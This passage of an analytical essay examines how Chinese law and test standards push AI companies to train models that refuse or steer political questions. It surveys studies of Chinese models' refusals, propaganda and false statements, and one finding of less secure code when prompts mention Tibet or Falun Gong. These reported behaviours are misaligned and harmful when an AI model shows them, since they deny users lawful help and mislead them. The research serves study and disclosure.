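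But people in China who used Twitter were a small and unusual group. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that about 160,000 people tweeted from the mainland on an average day, or 0.026% of its internet users. In Hong Kong, where the Great Firewall doesn't apply, the figure was 1.7%. Only 39% of mainland Twitter accounts were set to Chinese, compared with 99% on Weibo. Comparing only users within China removes the difference in location, but different kinds of people still choose to join each service.

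On 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, China suddenly blocked Instagram. This changed who joined Twitter, because many Instagram users installed virtual private networks (VPNs) to keep using Instagram, and these also gave them access to Twitter. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth place among iPhone downloads in China. The number of people posting on Instagram each day fell to 53% of its earlier level, a much smaller drop than a block would normally cause, and new Twitter accounts from China rose by more than 600% in a day.

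At first, the newcomers seemed more like Weibo's users than Twitter's established users. About 80% chose Chinese as their language, and almost 80% of the first accounts they followed belonged to entertainers, artists or sports figures. Hong Kong politics came up in 1% of the newcomers' first ten tweets, compared with 3% for established users. But Hobbs and Roberts found that by the second day, the newcomers mentioned it about as often as everyone else.

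The newcomers' early behaviour suggests that differences between users contributed to the topic gap, since people brought their taste in celebrities with them. Their quick change suggests that access to information, or being around more political users, also affects what people post. But the change was a few percentage points on one subject during a major crisis, and nobody compared it with what the same people were writing on Weibo. A change of that size would not make Weibo's list match Twitter's.

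Something similar happened when China locked down Wuhan in January 2020. Chang and colleagues (2022) studied the effect in *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China*. This account of their findings comes from a summary by Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship. The number of Twitter users sharing a location in China rose to 1.4 times its previous level and stayed 10% above it in the long term. About 320,000 people in China joined Twitter because of the crisis. Views of Chinese-language Wikipedia rose from 12.8 million to 13.9 million a day, with disproportionate increases for pages that China had previously blocked and for pages about its leaders. The researchers saw no such turn to sensitive politics in Germany, Italy, Iran or Russia, so the pandemic alone probably doesn't explain the change in China.

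Interest in politics, and the number of people willing to get around the firewall, can change within days. Events such as Chen's escape may have widened the topic gap in 2012, and a comparison from a quieter year might have shown a smaller one.

The share of the gap that restriction caused also depends on what counts as restriction. The block on Twitter strongly influenced who used which service, and years of censorship may have reduced people's interest in politics. If both count, restriction probably caused much of the gap, as premise 2 states. If only Sina's treatment of posts counts, there is good evidence that Sina suppressed talk of protests, but much less evidence that it kept politics in general off Weibo's list. None of these studies estimates what share of the gap either kind of restriction produced. The narrower sense is more relevant to AI, because an AI company that complies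 with Chinese law restricts its own product, as Sina did.

### Free posting and fixed questions

Most of these difficulties arise because posts on a microblog reflect their authors' interests and courage as well as the company's rules. A test of AI models avoids this, because the researcher can put the same question about Wukan to every model. If one model answers and another refuses, differences between their users cannot be the immediate reason. (They can still matter indirectly, if a developer trains a model on text that people wrote under censorship.)

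The 2013 experiment by King and colleagues comes closer to a test of this kind than other studies of Chinese social media. They chose the subject of each post and the account that submitted it, so they could measure how sites treated a subject without knowing how many people wanted to discuss it.

Testing a model with the same questions in every country can miss differences in what users experience, because it doesn't account for how often they ask about each topic. Suppose a chatbot refuses half of all sensitive prompts in every country. If sensitive prompts make up 10% of what people ask in Singapore and 1% in Brazil, the chatbot will refuse 5% of all prompts in Singapore and 0.5% in Brazil. A test with fixed questions would correctly find a 50% refusal rate in both countries, but it would miss that refusals were ten times as common for users in Singapore.

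## What Chinese law requires of AI services, and where it applies

Premise 3, that AI services face the same kind of restrictions as Weibo did, is largely a legal question, and the legal texts support it. They also matter for premise 4, because the main rules cover AI that companies offer to the public in mainland China but not AI they offer only elsewhere.

### The Interim Measures

The main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other government departments issued in July 2023. They took effect that August. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has an unofficial English translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

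Under Article 4, anyone who provides or uses a generative AI service must "uphold the Core Socialist Values", a set of virtues the Communist Party promotes. The article prohibits content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the nation's image or encourages separatism. It also prohibits terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and "fake and harmful information". Much of this repeats rules for websites that the State Council issued in 2000.

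The same article requires companies to make their services more accurate. An accurate answer about the killings of 4 June 1989 could well harm the nation's image, and the Measures contain no rule for choosing between the two duties.

An AI company's legal position differs from Sina's because Article 9 makes it responsible as the producer of what its service generates. If the company finds illegal content, Article 14 requires it to stop generating and transmitting that content, report it, and correct the problem through measures such as further training of the model. Sina could delete users' posts, but an AI company can change the model that produces the content, which can also affect people abroad who use the same weights.

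### Filing and penalties

Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. The Measures don't define the phrase, but a general-purpose chatbot open to the public presumably qualifies.

In January and February 2026, 48 new generative AI services completed filing, and 46 applications or functions completed a related registration procedure, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). Digital Policy Alert reports corresponding figures of 72 and 49 for March and April.

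The penalties in the Measures themselves are fairly mild. Article 21 refers regulators to existing laws and, where those don't cover a violation, allows warnings, public criticism and orders to correct the problem. Regulators can suspend a service if the company refuses to comply or the case is serious. PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) notes that the final text dropped the draft's fines and the power to terminate services. But companies can still be fined under the Cybersecurity Law.

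### The standard behind the filing

Article 4 is too vague to work as a test. In February 2024, TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published a more precise document, TC260-003. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) contains the English text. Companies that file a service should assess it against TC260-003 and submit a report.

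A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed in November 2025. Some of the companies that have to pass its tests, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek, helped to draft it. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but the standard's introduction says that it supports filing and testing. The research centre CSET published a translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). In its introduction to the translation, CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

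Both documents list 31 risks. Eight concern socialist values and closely follow Article 4. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations, and seven concern other people's rights. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, apply to services with special safety requirements, such as medical services. Most of the list would be unremarkable in other countries, but ChinaTalk's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard* calls political censorship the standard's "bottom line".

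The company prepares its own test materials. It needs at least 10,000 keywords, including 200 for each of the eight risks to socialist values, and should update them weekly. It also needs three sets of questions, which it should update monthly:

- at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, to check whether the model's answers contain prohibited content
- at least 500 questions that the model should refuse
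- at least 500 questions that the model should not refuse

The 2025 standard has these pass marks. The last column shows the result for an imaginary model that refuses every question.

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Model that refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of the 31 risks | 1,000 questions checked by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% | About 100%: pass |
| Questions to refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused | 100%: pass |
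| Questions to answer | 300 | At most 5% refused | 100%: fail |

The 90% requirement is in the main text of the 2025 standard. The two refusal rates appear only in an appendix "for reference", although they were requirements in the 2024 document.

### How a company would pass

A company that wants to launch a general chatbot in China must first screen its training data. It must reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", and filter the rest. Reviewers must check at least 4,000 items by hand and find at least 96% of them acceptable. Software must check at least 10% of all the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass.

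The company then puts 1,000 questions to the trained model, and reviewers find prohibited content in 180 of the answers. The score is 82%, so the model fails. To reach 90%, the company has to fix 80 answers. It could teach the model to answer those questions acceptably or to refuse them. Both count equally, since a polite refusal doesn't incite, insult or defame anyone. Refusal is probably also the easier option, because the company doesn't have to decide which facts about a sensitive event are acceptable. (A refusal might count against a medical or financial service, where unhelpful answers are one of the listed risks.)

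The model then gets 300 questions from the set it should refuse, and it must refuse at least 285. Even an accurate and careful answer to one of these questions counts as a failure, so the official test rewards refusal on the listed subjects.

The third set prevents the company from making its model refuse every question about China. It covers the country's political system, beliefs, image, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, and the model may refuse at most 15 of 300 questions. But this test only counts refusals, so an answer that repeats the official position passes, and such an answer is also unlikely to harm the nation's image. The tests therefore reward steering on questions about Chinese politics that a model may not refuse.

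The standard lists categories and doesn't name events such as Wukan or Tiananmen, so each company has to decide which questions belong in which set. Under TC260-003, a company may also run the assessment itself, as long as the managers responsible sign the report. Censorship is therefore delegated to companies, as it was to Sina, and two companies could pass while refusing quite different questions.

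### Filters, training and language

A company can't pass the 90% test just by adding a service filter that deletes bad answers, because the test applies to the model's output before any other processing. This gives the company a strong reason to train the restrictions into the weights. It may have other options, such as adding hidden instructions to each user's question, because the answer would still come directly from the model.

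The 2025 standard goes a little further in this direction. TC260-003 listed the duty to refuse extreme questions among the safety measures for the service, alongside items such as monitoring staff. The CSET translation of the 2025 standard lists it under the safety of the model's output. Services still need filters, because both documents require companies to check what users type, using keywords or software that classifies text.

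These rules don't require a company to use the same weights abroad. It could train a separate version for other countries, but that costs money. If it used a single version everywhere, refusals trained into that version would also occur abroad.

The new standard also recommends that question sets cover every language the service supports, "such as Chinese and English". TC260-003 had no such provision, so a company following it could test only in Chinese and leave its model's English answers unchanged. If companies follow the new recommendation, the differences between languages that researchers measured before November 2025 may have shrunk since.

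### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The CAC enforces these rules partly through campaigns. In April 2025 it began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI (Wininger, *China Launches Special Campaign*). The first phase included removing unauthorised AI apps (Xinhua, *China launches special crackdown on abuse of AI technology*, 2025). By 20 June the authorities had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, 960,000 pieces of content and 3,700 accounts (Jiang, *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products*, 2025).

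Much of this activity may have taken place in Shanghai. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reported eight days earlier that the city had removed more than 820,000 posts and about 2,700 AI agents. The city's targets included unregistered AI services.

A four-month campaign followed in April 2026. This time the CAC explicitly planned to check whether models were registered, how companies reviewed the models' safety and what data they used for training, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026) reports that the first phase removed over 14,000 AI products, six million pieces of content and nine open-source datasets. That phase's targets included unfiled models and weak content filtering, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026),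 a newsletter from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree.

In September the CAC reported the removal of 5.61 million items and action against 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). These totals are lower than July's, so they probably cover only the second phase. The CAC also said that the companies behind four big chatbots (Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot) had tightened their review of training data and output.

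The campaigns show that companies have reason to take filing seriously. They are weaker evidence about political content, because the published totals don't separate it from fraud, pornography and fake videos of celebrities. The examples the CAC published in September involved impersonation, sexual material and content harmful to minors.

Since 15 July 2026, China has also had special measures for AI companions and other services that imitate a human personality for continuing emotional interaction. They apply to services for the public in mainland China, according to the Japanese translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026) reports that Doubao and Qwen decided to switch off their custom agents by that date. An evaluation from June would then no longer have described either app in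 full.

Other changes are still pending. In July, the CAC published a draft revision of the general rules for internet services that would require providers to keep verifying users' account information, according to Mok's *Measures for the Administration of Internet Information Services* (2026). Merits & Tree report that the government also said that month it would speed up work on a general AI law.

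### Who counts as the public in mainland China

Under Article 2, the Interim Measures apply to the use of generative AI to provide services to the public in mainland China. They don't apply to companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering such a service. The law firm Han Kun (2023) reads this as excluding research and internal use. A laboratory in Beijing can therefore test an unrestricted model, and a bank can use one internally, without breaching the Measures.

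"Mainland" excludes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. The Measures therefore don't cover a chatbot available only in Hong Kong, although Hong Kong is part of China.

The Measures don't define "the public". They expressly cover services provided through an API, so a company can't avoid them by offering its model only to programmers. But it is unclear whether a company that sells API access to a few business customers serves the public. It is also unclear whether the Measures apply to a service meant for other countries if people in China reach it through a virtual private network.

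### Four cases

A chatbot for the general public in mainland China is the simplest case. The Measures apply in full, and the company almost certainly has to file the service and pass the tests.

Suppose the same company offers a separate app only to users abroad. On a plain reading of Article 2, the Interim Measures don't apply to this app, because it doesn't serve the mainland public. The company would still have to restrict its mainland chatbot, but it could lawfully give users in Brazil a version without those restrictions.

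An older set of rules makes this less certain. The *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (Deep Synthesis Provisions) took effect in January 2023 and covers anyone who applies deep synthesis technology "within" mainland China to provide an internet service. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a legal overview, explains that "deep synthesis" includes generating text. Article 6 of the Provisions bans the use of such services to produce illegal information or harm the nation's image. If the company runs its overseas app from servers in Shanghai, it arguably applies the technology in China even though all its users are elsewhere. The wording allows this reading, but regulators may not enforce it. To be safe, the company could run the app from Singapore or keep the restrictions.

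In the third case, the company publishes its model's weights, and an American firm runs them for customers in the United States. The Interim Measures don't bind the American firm, since it serves nobody in mainland China. It is harder to determine whether they bind the company for publishing the weights, because the text contains nothing about open weights.

Article 22 treats a model as "technology" and defines a provider as someone who uses the technology to provide a service. Publishing a file doesn't by itself generate text for anyone, so it looks more like supplying technology than providing a service. On this reading, a developer doesn't have to file just to publish weights. But publishing could arguably count as a service, since people in China can download the file too and Article 22 includes services provided through "other means". The Deep Synthesis Provisions also require some "technical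 supporters" of services to file their algorithms, according to 解 and colleagues. A developer whose weights other companies use in China might count as one.

A model that runs on the user's own device can be subject to the rules if a company offers it as a finished service. The 2025 standard requires such services to include a keyword filter on the device and to update it whenever the device is online. According to Merits & Tree, the CAC announced in July 2026 that seven AI services for phones had completed filing.

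China's treatment of open-weight models may be changing. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that version 3.0 of the CAC's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September, extends oversight to open-source models. Earlier versions were guidance, not law, so this one may not create a duty to file. Whether it does may make little difference to the American host's customers, because any trained refusals stay in the weights whether or not the law covers publication.

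The last case is a foreign model offered in China. The Interim Measures apply to services for the mainland public wherever the provider is based, and the Library of Congress' *China* (2023) gives ChatGPT as an example of the kind of service they regulate. If a foreign service doesn't comply, Article 20 requires the CAC to have other authorities take "technical measures", which probably means blocking it, as China blocked Twitter. People in China would then be unable to use even a restricted version of the service.

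A foreign company can also try to comply. Apple Intelligence and Samsung's Galaxy AI were among the seven phone services that completed filing. But a foreign brand's phone may run a Chinese model. The same issue of the newsletter reports that Samsung will put models from ModelBest, a Beijing company, on several of its phones. A Samsung phone tested in Seoul and another tested in Shanghai could therefore use different weights under the same product name.

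A Chinese company might instead build its own chatbot on a foreign model. TC260-003 allowed this only if the foreign model had completed filing. The 2025 standard omits that condition, and it is unclear whether regulators still apply it. Even if they don't, the chatbot would have to pass the same tests as any other, so the company would probably have to retrain the foreign model before launch.

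## How Chinese models' answers differ from those of other models

China's rules give companies a reason to make their models refuse some political questions and answer others with the official position. Most Chinese models that researchers have tested do at least one of these, but by 2026 they differed widely, and some criticised the Chinese government quite freely. Nearly all the evidence comes from comparing different developers' models, so it doesn't show whether any one model behaves differently depending on the country it is used in.

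### Forms of divergence

A model can fail to give a full and accurate answer by refusing, steering or stating something false, and Pan and Xu collected examples of each. ChatGLM, an early Chinese model, refused by apologizing and explaining that it could only provide "objective information". Asked about internet censorship, a Chinese model steered its answer by repeating an official phrase, that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law", and by leaving out the Great Firewall. A Chinese model also falsely described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

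Users can see a refusal, but they will notice an omission only if they already know the missing fact. False statements are the hardest to interpret, because models also invent things when their training text contained little about a subject. Pan and Xu acknowledge that this may explain some of the wrong answers they found. It is less convincing for errors about the Tiananmen protests of 1989, because a vast amount has been written about them in English. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) report that Alibaba's Qwen3 models often make false statements about those protests and about Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans.

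The form can also change between versions of the same developer's model. According to China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025), DeepSeek's original R1 model tended to withhold facts or dismiss critical ones as "bias". Its update, R1-0528, recited Party positions outright, for example that Tibet is an inalienable part of China.

### Pan and Xu's questions

Pan and Xu mostly chose subjects that the Chinese state demonstrably suppresses. They drew their 145 questions from events that King and colleagues had found to be censored on social media, Human Rights Watch's reports on China for 2015 to 2022, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually before it blocked the whole Chinese edition in 2015. The refusal rates therefore apply to a deliberately difficult set of questions, and ordinary users would encounter refusals much less often.

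When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even excluding refusals.

Pan and Xu counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "sorry", "I cannot" or "I do not know" and was no longer than 100 characters. This method agreed with human judgement more than 90% of the time, but it counts honest admissions of ignorance as refusals and probably misses long evasions. Among the American models, a version of Llama 2 modified to be "uncensored" had the highest refusal rate, 2.8%, so the method evidently counts a few answers that aren't censorship.

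The two groups overlap more on accuracy. About 8% of responses from BaiChuan and ChatGLM were completely inaccurate, meaning they lacked the key components of a correct answer, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models and around 22% for DeepSeek. These figures understate how often models that refuse a lot are wrong when they do answer, because a model can't give a wrong answer to a question it declines. If the percentages refer to all responses, about 21% of the answers BaiChuan did give were completely inaccurate, as were about a third of DeepSeek's.

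### What the less sensitive questions rule out

General weakness, or caution that developers think Chinese customers want, can't fully explain why Chinese models refuse more often than other models. Either should produce a similar gap on less sensitive political questions. Pan and Xu found a much smaller gap on 30 of the 145 questions, which cover less sensitive matters such as regulations, historical events and top leaders. They selected these by judgement, then checked that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, returned information about them.

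Training data is harder to rule out as an explanation. Decades of deletion have left gaps in Chinese online text on the topics of the sensitive questions. A model that learned from this text might do badly on those questions and well on the 30 others even if nobody had trained it to refuse. Pan and Xu therefore also asked their questions in English, where the gaps should matter less. Models refused somewhat less often in English, as this explanation predicts. But the difference between languages within a model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and non-Chinese models.

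State media may also affect what models write. Waight (2026) traces how text that the Chinese state scripts or curates enters the training data of commercial models, and finds that models portray governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less media freedom. This could explain some steering by both Chinese and American models. It poorly explains why a model would give a standard apology and no answer, which looks more like something a developer trained the model to do.

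ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, came out before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. This timing is another hint that regulation contributed to the refusals, but ChatGLM's academic origins might explain its lower refusal rate equally well. Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved that regulation caused the refusals, since they compared existing models and could not vary the rules.

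Three of their four Chinese models date from 2023, and even DeepSeek's model of early 2025 is now old, but the question set is still useful. In October 2026 Interpretic AI, which distributes a Qwen model modified to remove the censorship, put the questions to the original Qwen3.8-27B in Chinese. According to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), another language model judged 98 of 113 answers to sensitive questions (87%) to be censored. Interpretic has an interest in a high number, and it hasn't disclosed which model did the judging or whether anyone checked the results by hand. It also seems likely that the judge counted steering as censorship, in which case the figure isn't comparable with the refusal rates above.

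### The same request about different countries

A more revealing test is to change one detail of a request and see whether a model still helps. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this with ten models in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. Four were Chinese (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6), four were American (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), and two were smaller open-weight models.

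The researchers wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity on 18 topics, in 12 versions each. A request asked for help either with expressing an opinion or with organising other people. It either supported or opposed the government. And it was about China, a foreign democracy or an invented place, with only the city names and the word for the government changed. The place belonged to the request, so this was not a test of where the user was. These are the shares of English requests that the models explicitly refused:

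| Models | Request about China | Request about a foreign democracy | Request about an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for instance, wrote a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but declined to do so for Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels instead. General caution about petitions can't explain the difference, because the activity was the same. Naming a real place can't explain it either, because requests about foreign and invented places had similar results.

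The American models also refused more often when the request was about China, but the gap was 23 percentage points, compared with 62 for the Chinese models. The American models may have treated political organising in China as dangerous for the user, although Liu and colleagues did not test this. If so, the same caution could explain part of the Chinese models' larger gap.

The refusals partly resemble the social media censorship that King and colleagues described, which targeted collective action more than criticism. Averaged over all three kinds of place, the Chinese models refused 60% of requests to organise people and 33% of requests to express an opinion. They refused 54% of requests to organise even when the purpose was to support the government. But they were less tolerant of criticism than the censors of 2011 seem to have been, and refused 42% of requests that merely criticised a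 government. The rate was presumably higher for criticism of the Chinese government, since the 42% average includes foreign and invented governments.

The models could tell political criticism apart from requests about organising people. When Liu and colleagues asked them in Chinese to classify the requests instead of helping with them, three of the four recognised 95% of the time that political criticism didn't involve organising anyone. Doubao refused to classify some requests, all of them about organising people in China.

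A broader comparison in the same study was inconclusive. The researchers gave the models harmful political requests, such as help with manipulating an election or staging a coup, and similarly harmful nonpolitical requests. The Chinese models refused more than the American ones, and the gap was 18 points larger for the political requests. But 17 of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four produce a difference at least that large. Excluding GPT-4o and Gemini changed the 18-point difference to about −1.

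Whether Chinese models refuse "political" requests more often than other models depends on which requests and which American models researchers choose. In *Model Audit*, a check of newer models that follows up on Waight's work, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the prompts and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5%. Both rates are far above 2.8%, the highest rate for any American model in Pan and Xu's study, though the two studies used different prompts. The evidence that Chinese models differ from others is much stronger for requests about China than for requests about politics in general.

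### Chinese models that criticise China

Researchers can also ask a model to write true criticism of China. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked models to write social media posts making given claims. They work for pattrn.ai, a company that tracks state propaganda, and mainly wanted to know whether models would help spread state propaganda. As a control, they used 50 harmless claims, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics, and 50 well-founded criticisms of China, such as that its military violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. They phrased each request in four ways, always in English. The table shows, for some of the models, the share of requests that produced a post with the claim at full strength.

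| Model | Developer's country | Harmless claims | Claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | 96% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | China | 88% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 96% | 41% |
| GLM 5.2 | China | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | United States | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | United States | 98% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | United States | 70% | 83% |

GLM 5.2 wrote critical posts about as readily as Gemini and more readily than GPT-5.6 Sol, so not every Chinese model avoids these subjects in English.

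This measure includes some steering, since a post that removed most of a claim's force didn't count. For Kimi, it also includes blocking by a service filter, which stopped 55 of the 200 China-critical requests. Only about a third of the requests that got past the filter produced the post, so the model itself apparently restricted its answers too.

*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), an October study for the evaluation company Vals AI, found a similar mixture when it put hundreds of sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models. Asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash began its answer with "Yes" and cited extensive documentation by the United Nations and others. DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions. Other recent Chinese models rarely refused, but they often endorsed the Chinese government's positions.

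Lingua Sinica found that the earlier GLM-4.7 consistently failed to answer sensitive questions, although it gave detailed advice about typhoons and tourism. It tended to stop as soon as it reached a sensitive element, such as a mention of activists. Either the model itself or a filter on the service might have caused this, so GLM 5.2's apparent greater openness may partly reflect how people accessed the two models.

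None of these studies establishes why only some Chinese models answer critically, but several explanations are plausible. Each company writes its own list of questions to refuse, so their models are likely to differ. A model that openly describes China's human rights violations would probably have trouble passing the official tests, so GLM's developer may offer the public in China a different version of the model, or the same one with hidden instructions.

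Language may also be part of the explanation, since until November 2025 companies could run the official tests in Chinese only. Quelle and colleagues tested only in English, so their result for GLM 5.2 is weak evidence of how the model answers in Chinese.

### What a count of refusals leaves out

Refusals make up a smaller share of the restriction in Chinese than in English. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese with the Chinese models, the models often deflected instead of refusing. For example, they referred the user to official channels or gave answers too heavily qualified to be much help. Such responses made up 23% of the political answers in Chinese and 2% in English.

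If a model refused 40% of requests in English and deflected 2%, and refused 30% in Chinese and deflected 23%, it would fail to help with 42% of requests in English and 53% in Chinese. (The refusal rates are invented.) A researcher who counted only refusals would wrongly conclude that the model was more open in Chinese.

The gap in refusals between requests about China and requests about foreign countries fell from 62 points in English to about 20 in Chinese. Deflection explained only part of this difference. When Liu and colleagues counted it as a failure to help, the gap in Chinese grew but remained smaller than the gap in English. The models weren't necessarily more helpful about China in Chinese, because the gap would also shrink if they were less helpful about other countries. The results in Chinese are preliminary, and without American models for comparison they don't show how much of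 the deflection is specific to Chinese developers.

Most of the models Ozerov tested, including American ones, were more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. The difference was much larger for Chinese models. The shared pattern fits Waight's explanation, since state media could affect every model that learns from Chinese text, but the larger difference for Chinese models suggests that their developers also contribute to it.

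Older tests found less difference between languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, gave five Chinese models ten false claims from Chinese state-affiliated media. The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low cost open source AI models* reports that the models repeated the claims or dodged the question 60% of the time in English and 67% in Mandarin. With only ten claims, the seven-point gap could easily be due to chance.

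Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) describes how the German company Aleph Alpha tried to measure steering and refusal together, using a benchmark of 967 hand-picked questions on subjects that are sensitive in China. Six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot each gave balanced answers to between 17% and 41% of the questions. Otherwise they repeated official doctrine, evaded the question or refused. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of the questions. Claude Sonnet 5 gave balanced answers to 70% of the questions and Mistral Small to 92%.

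Aleph Alpha sells "sovereign" AI to governments and companies, so it benefits if Chinese competitors look unreliable, though Jarvis AI notes that Aleph Alpha published its method and sample answers. A more general problem is that somebody has to decide what counts as balanced. Vals AI's score has this problem too, because it counts any answer that sides with government authority as leaning towards China, even on questions of values, where factual errors aren't at issue. Measuring refusal rates avoids most of these judgements but misses many of the ways current models differ.

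Steering can also appear in answers about other countries. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (Central European Institute of Asian Studies, 2026) reports that some Chinese models recited China's official positions when asked about human rights, opposition or minorities elsewhere, and sometimes left out the other country entirely. In Aleph Alpha's benchmark, Qwen 3.6 answered a question about censorship in the United States with a fairly balanced description at first, but ended by defending China's approach to the internet.

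Non-Chinese models may pick up these habits from Chinese ones. Aleph Alpha found the Party line in 17% of answers from Nvidia's Nemotron Cascade 2 and attributed this to training data generated by DeepSeek and Qwen models. But those models produced about 3,500 of the 9.3 million training records, or 0.04%, which seems very little to cause such a large effect. Confirming Aleph Alpha's explanation would require removing those records and retraining the model.

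### Political subjects in ordinary tasks

There are small signs that the restrictions reach beyond political questions, so people who use Chinese models for other work may notice them too. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, perhaps because of nearby rock inscriptions that praise Mao Zedong. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)* (2025) found that the bias in DeepSeek-R1 extended to cultural and lifestyle content. In Ozerov's tests of routine tasks, some models, including OpenAI's latest image model, inserted official terms that imply Taiwan is part of China, so this problem isn't confined to Chinese developers.

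Errors in computer code could do more damage. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, tested whether DeepSeek-R1 writes less secure code when a prompt mentions a subject that is sensitive in China. The researchers ran the model's weights themselves, so no filter on DeepSeek's own service could interfere. They combined 50 programming tasks with 121 versions of an instruction that told the model whom the code was for, such as a financial institution in Taiwan. The customer had no bearing on the task. They tried each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts.

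Another language model then rated the security of the code. It identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 responses that a human also rated. DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time without any trigger. The rate was 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, an increase of about 8 percentage points, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%.

CrowdStrike tested 121 triggers with 250 prompts each, and the highest rate would have been well above 19% even if no trigger had any effect. If the prompts were independent and the true rate was 19%, each trigger's rate would have a typical random error of about 2.5 points, and the highest of the 121 rates would probably be around 25%. The Tibet figure is only slightly above that. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, and effects for three related subjects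 are more convincing than an effect for one. But it doesn't publish the rates for the other triggers, which readers would need to judge the pattern.

The refusals in this study are clearer evidence. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while the Western models almost always complied. It often worked out a detailed plan before refusing. The researchers ran the weights without any filter, so the refusals came from the model's training.

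CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write less secure code. It suggests instead that training the model to follow the Party's values may have taught it to associate these groups with something bad, and that this association then affected its work more generally. CrowdStrike did not test this hypothesis in the study.

### Attempts to confirm the code findings

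The nearest thing to a replication is *What's in America's Code?*, from the American consulting firm Booz Allen. It compares four newer Chinese models (DeepSeek V4-Pro, MiniMax M2.5, Qwen3-Coder and Kimi K2.5) with Claude Opus 4.6, in tests that Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* dates to May 2026. Its main result concerns a different customer, a US federal agency. When the prompt mentioned the agency, the vulnerability score rose by 130% for one Chinese model, 20% for another and 5% for a third. It fell by 18% for the fourth and didn't change for Claude.

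Three increases out of four isn't strong evidence when one is only 5%, and the samples were small. The models refused so often that Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of 3,389 runs. That averages fewer than eight runs for each combination of the five models and 27 triggers, though the researchers repeated the most important tests more often. They also used the triggers that CrowdStrike had found significant, including a financial institution in Tibet, but their main security comparison leaves those results out, so it neither confirms nor refutes CrowdStrike's finding about Tibet.

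The test of refusals was better designed. Booz Allen asked for software that US agencies might use against China and for equivalent software against Russia, such as tools to detect Chinese and Russian hackers. A model that refused military or intelligence work in general should refuse both versions. According to the report, the Chinese models complied with every Russian version and refused every Chinese one. But its chart of refusal rates for the China-related tasks shows none above 80%, so the claim about refusals must be exaggerated. A clear difference between the Chinese and Russian versions would still fit Liu and colleagues' finding that the country in the request matters a great deal.

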